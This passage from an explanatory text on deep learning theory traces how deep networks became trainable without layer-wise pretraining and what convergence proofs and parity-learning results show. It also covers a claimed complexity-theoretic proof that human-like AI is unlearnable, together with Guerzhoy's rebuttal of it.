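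LeCun's own results with convolutional networks give little support to that explanation. Pretraining the first layer lowered the test error on MNIST from 0.70% to 0.60%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000. But the network that started from random weights had already fitted all but about six of the 60,000 training digits (0.01%), so it was not stuck in a poor minimum. Pretraining led to a solution that worked slightly better on new digits.

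Within a few years, researchers were training deep networks well without pretraining. In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used plain backpropagation on networks with up to 12 million weights. By adding distorted copies of the digits and using a graphics processor, they reached a test error of 0.35%. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network with 60 million weights from a random start and won the main image recognition competition by a wide margin. Deep networks therefore did not need layer-by-layer pretraining, at least for tasks with plenty of labelled data. Today's language models also go through "pretraining", but all their layers learn together, and the purpose is to learn from a huge amount of text.

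### Why deep networks became easier to train

Part of the original difficulty came from shrinking error signals and had little to do with local minima. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of each unit it passes through, and the traditional S-shaped unit has a slope of at most 0.25. After ten layers, this factor alone can shrink the signal to about a millionth, so the early layers hardly learn. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) used units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These units have a slope of 1 when active. With them and enough labelled data, networks without pretraining did as well as pretrained ones.

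The size of the starting weights matters for a similar reason. Suppose a linear unit adds 1,000 independent inputs, each with a variance of 1. If the weights have a variance of 1/1,000, the output also has a variance of 1. If their variance is twice as large, the variance of the signal doubles at every layer and is about a million times too large after 20 layers. In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (2010), Glorot and Bengio chose starting weights that keep the signal roughly the same size as it passes forward and backward through the network.

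Very deep networks were still hard to train. He, Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer network fitted its *training* images worse than a 20-layer one. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and passing the result through the rest unchanged, so the worse fit was a failure of training. Their ResNet solved the problem by adding shortcuts that make it easy to leave a signal unchanged.

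In *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues argued that saddle points are much more common than poor local minima on the error surfaces of large networks. At a local minimum, the surface must curve upwards in every direction. If each of 100 directions were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, the chance of this would be about 10⁻³⁰. Real curvatures do not meet these assumptions, but experiments on small networks supported the broader claim. Flat points with a high error usually had directions that led down, and those with few such directions had a low error.

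*Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2018) proved that poor local minima exist when a network with 6 to 20 hidden units learns to copy another network of the same size. In experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in these minima. Making the learning network slightly larger than the one it had to copy mostly solved this problem. This result closely matches LeCun's 2007 advice and is consistent with Blum and Rivest's theorem, which restricts the learner to a network of minimal size.

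### Proofs of convergence

Later theorems guarantee that gradient descent will fit any training set without contradictory examples if the network is wide enough. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Zhai and colleagues, 2018) gives such a proof for one hidden layer. In outline, it has three steps:

1. Let r be the list of the network's errors on the n training examples. One small step of gradient descent changes r by roughly −ηHr, where η is the step size and H is a table of similarities between the examples.
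2. Suppose that H stays fixed and that its smallest eigenvalue, λ, is above zero. Each step then shrinks the overall error by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 0.01, less than 0.005% of the error remains after 1,000 steps.
3. In a very wide network, many weights share each change, so every weight moves only slightly and H stays almost fixed.

The proof requires a width that grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, this is about 5 × 10²⁸ hidden units, before counting other factors. Later proofs require far smaller widths, but the original figure is so large that the theorem cannot explain why networks of ordinary size train well.

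The third step is also unrealistic because a network whose H hardly changes behaves like a kernel machine with a fixed kernel and learns almost no features, unlike a network of ordinary width. The theorems do show that gradient descent can reach zero training error despite a non-convex error surface. They do not explain how training finds useful features or contradict the NP-completeness results, which concern much smaller networks.

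### What stayed hard

Hidden parity remains hard to learn even with more units and better starting weights. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of network to find the parity of k hidden bits among n. Ordinary gradient training succeeded for small k, and the number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k. This is close to the best that a method based on averages can do. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible sets of three and about 100 million times as many sets of ten.

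The error in these experiments stayed at chance for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the weights for the right bits had been growing slightly all along, so the network had not found the answer by luck. A flat learning curve is therefore weak evidence that a network will never learn a task.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues demonstrated a remedy in an experiment where each example was a set of k small pictures, each containing one sloping line. The task was to say whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. One system learned only from the final answer, while the other also received the correct slope of every line during training. As k grew, the first system soon fell far behind and eventually made no progress, although it had 20,000 training steps and the second had only 2,500. Providing the slopes splits one hard task into several easy ones, but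 this requires more labels and some knowledge of how the task breaks down.

The same remedy works for hidden parity if the training data contain the running parity after two of the ten bits, then after three, and so on. The first step has only 4,950 possible pairs, and each later step combines the previous result with one new bit, chosen from at most 98. In total, the learner must distinguish about 5,700 possibilities instead of 1.7 × 10¹³. Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that such intermediate labels make parity learnable with gradient descent. Kim and Suzuki proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a one-layer transformer can then learn it in a single gradient step.

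A transformer that writes out running parities can compute the parity of a long string, but it still has to learn which steps to write. Much human text contains worked steps, such as proofs and calculations, which may be one reason training on it succeeds where training on answers alone would not. This explanation is plausible, but theorems about parity cannot confirm it.

Depth and learnability can also conflict. *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* reports a result by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz for data with a fractal structure. If a function requires so much depth that no shallow network does better than chance, gradient descent fails on the deep network too. Training may therefore be unable to find the functions for which depth helps most. For other data sources, *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* proves that gradient training, one layer at a time, learns functions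 that shallow networks cannot express efficiently.

### A claimed proof that human-like AI is unlearnable

A much broader claim appeared in 2024. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, announced a proof that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. She has to find a program A of limited length that satisfies

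probability that A's behaviour suits situation s ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε.

Here |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |Bₛ| is the number that a person might show in that situation, and ε is a small margin. If 4 of 16 possible replies are suitable, a random choice is suitable 25% of the time, and 26% might be enough. Her method also does not have to succeed every time. The margin and the method's success rate may both shrink as situations become more complex, provided they shrink no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the complexity.

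The proof depends on a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara about two kinds of data source. In the first kind, some short, efficient program predicts every yes-or-no label. In the second, no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara proved that telling the two apart is intractable. The rest of the argument is as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method.
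2. Someone could run it several times on an unknown source of one of these kinds and test the resulting programs on new samples.
3. If the best program beats chance, the source is of the first kind, and otherwise it is almost certainly of the second.
4. That would be a fast way to tell the two kinds apart, which Hirahara's theorem rules out.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that current systems are "decoys" which seem human-like only in undemanding tests. They extend the claim to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also make a more modest point, that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without showing that a feasible method for building it exists.

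Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the meaning of the data source changes during the proof. At the start it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the second step above it is any source that an efficient program can sample from. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's sources, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof does establish that no feasible method learns from *every* such source, a result familiar since Valiant's work in 1984.

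Guerzhoy supports this by drawing an absurd consequence from the proof. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs and conclude that nobody can learn to classify them. The same reasoning would rule out learning even the trivial task of deciding whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases. The seating puzzle, for example, is easy if every group has only two members, because seating one guest determines where that guest's partners must sit.

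Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as Dr. Ingenia's, because perfect data make hers easier. But allowing her data to come from any source makes her task harder, possibly by far more than perfect data make it easier, so their conclusion does not follow.

Guerzhoy sees three obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. They would also have to deal with inductive bias, because a learner whose preferences suit human behaviour could succeed where a blind search fails. Finally, pointing out that people can carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption, is not enough. People usually need pen and paper for this, and if the written steps are in the training data, the task may become easy. Removing the steps and the secret key from the data makes the task hard but also unnatural.

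His objection seems to refute the proof, though it does not show that human-like behaviour is learnable, and he does not claim that it does. Some direct evidence also indicates that human data differ from the hard sources. Zhao cites work by Jiang and colleagues on how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Such a learner can extract almost none from the output of a secure random-number generator but a lot from text, far more than from images.

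Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, but the next word a person writes is a human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite test can refute it. On that reading, though, the theorem does not specify a level of complexity at which present methods must fail, so it cannot support a forecast for the next few decades.

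*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original claim, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorted the main arguments against language models by the kind of limit they assert. He found that many were claims about learnability, even when they seemed to be about what a machine could not compute or represent. He cited the claimed proof as an example of why formal statements are useful, since its precision made it possible to find the gap.

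He also questions whether sceptics may assume that P ≠ NP. Physical processes on Earth produced people who use language. If producing such beings were intractable, he argues, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. This argument is less convincing than his reply to the proof, because his own earlier reasoning offers a simpler explanation. Evolution solved one particular problem, which may be an easy case of a generally hard kind of problem, and that would be consistent with P ≠ NP.
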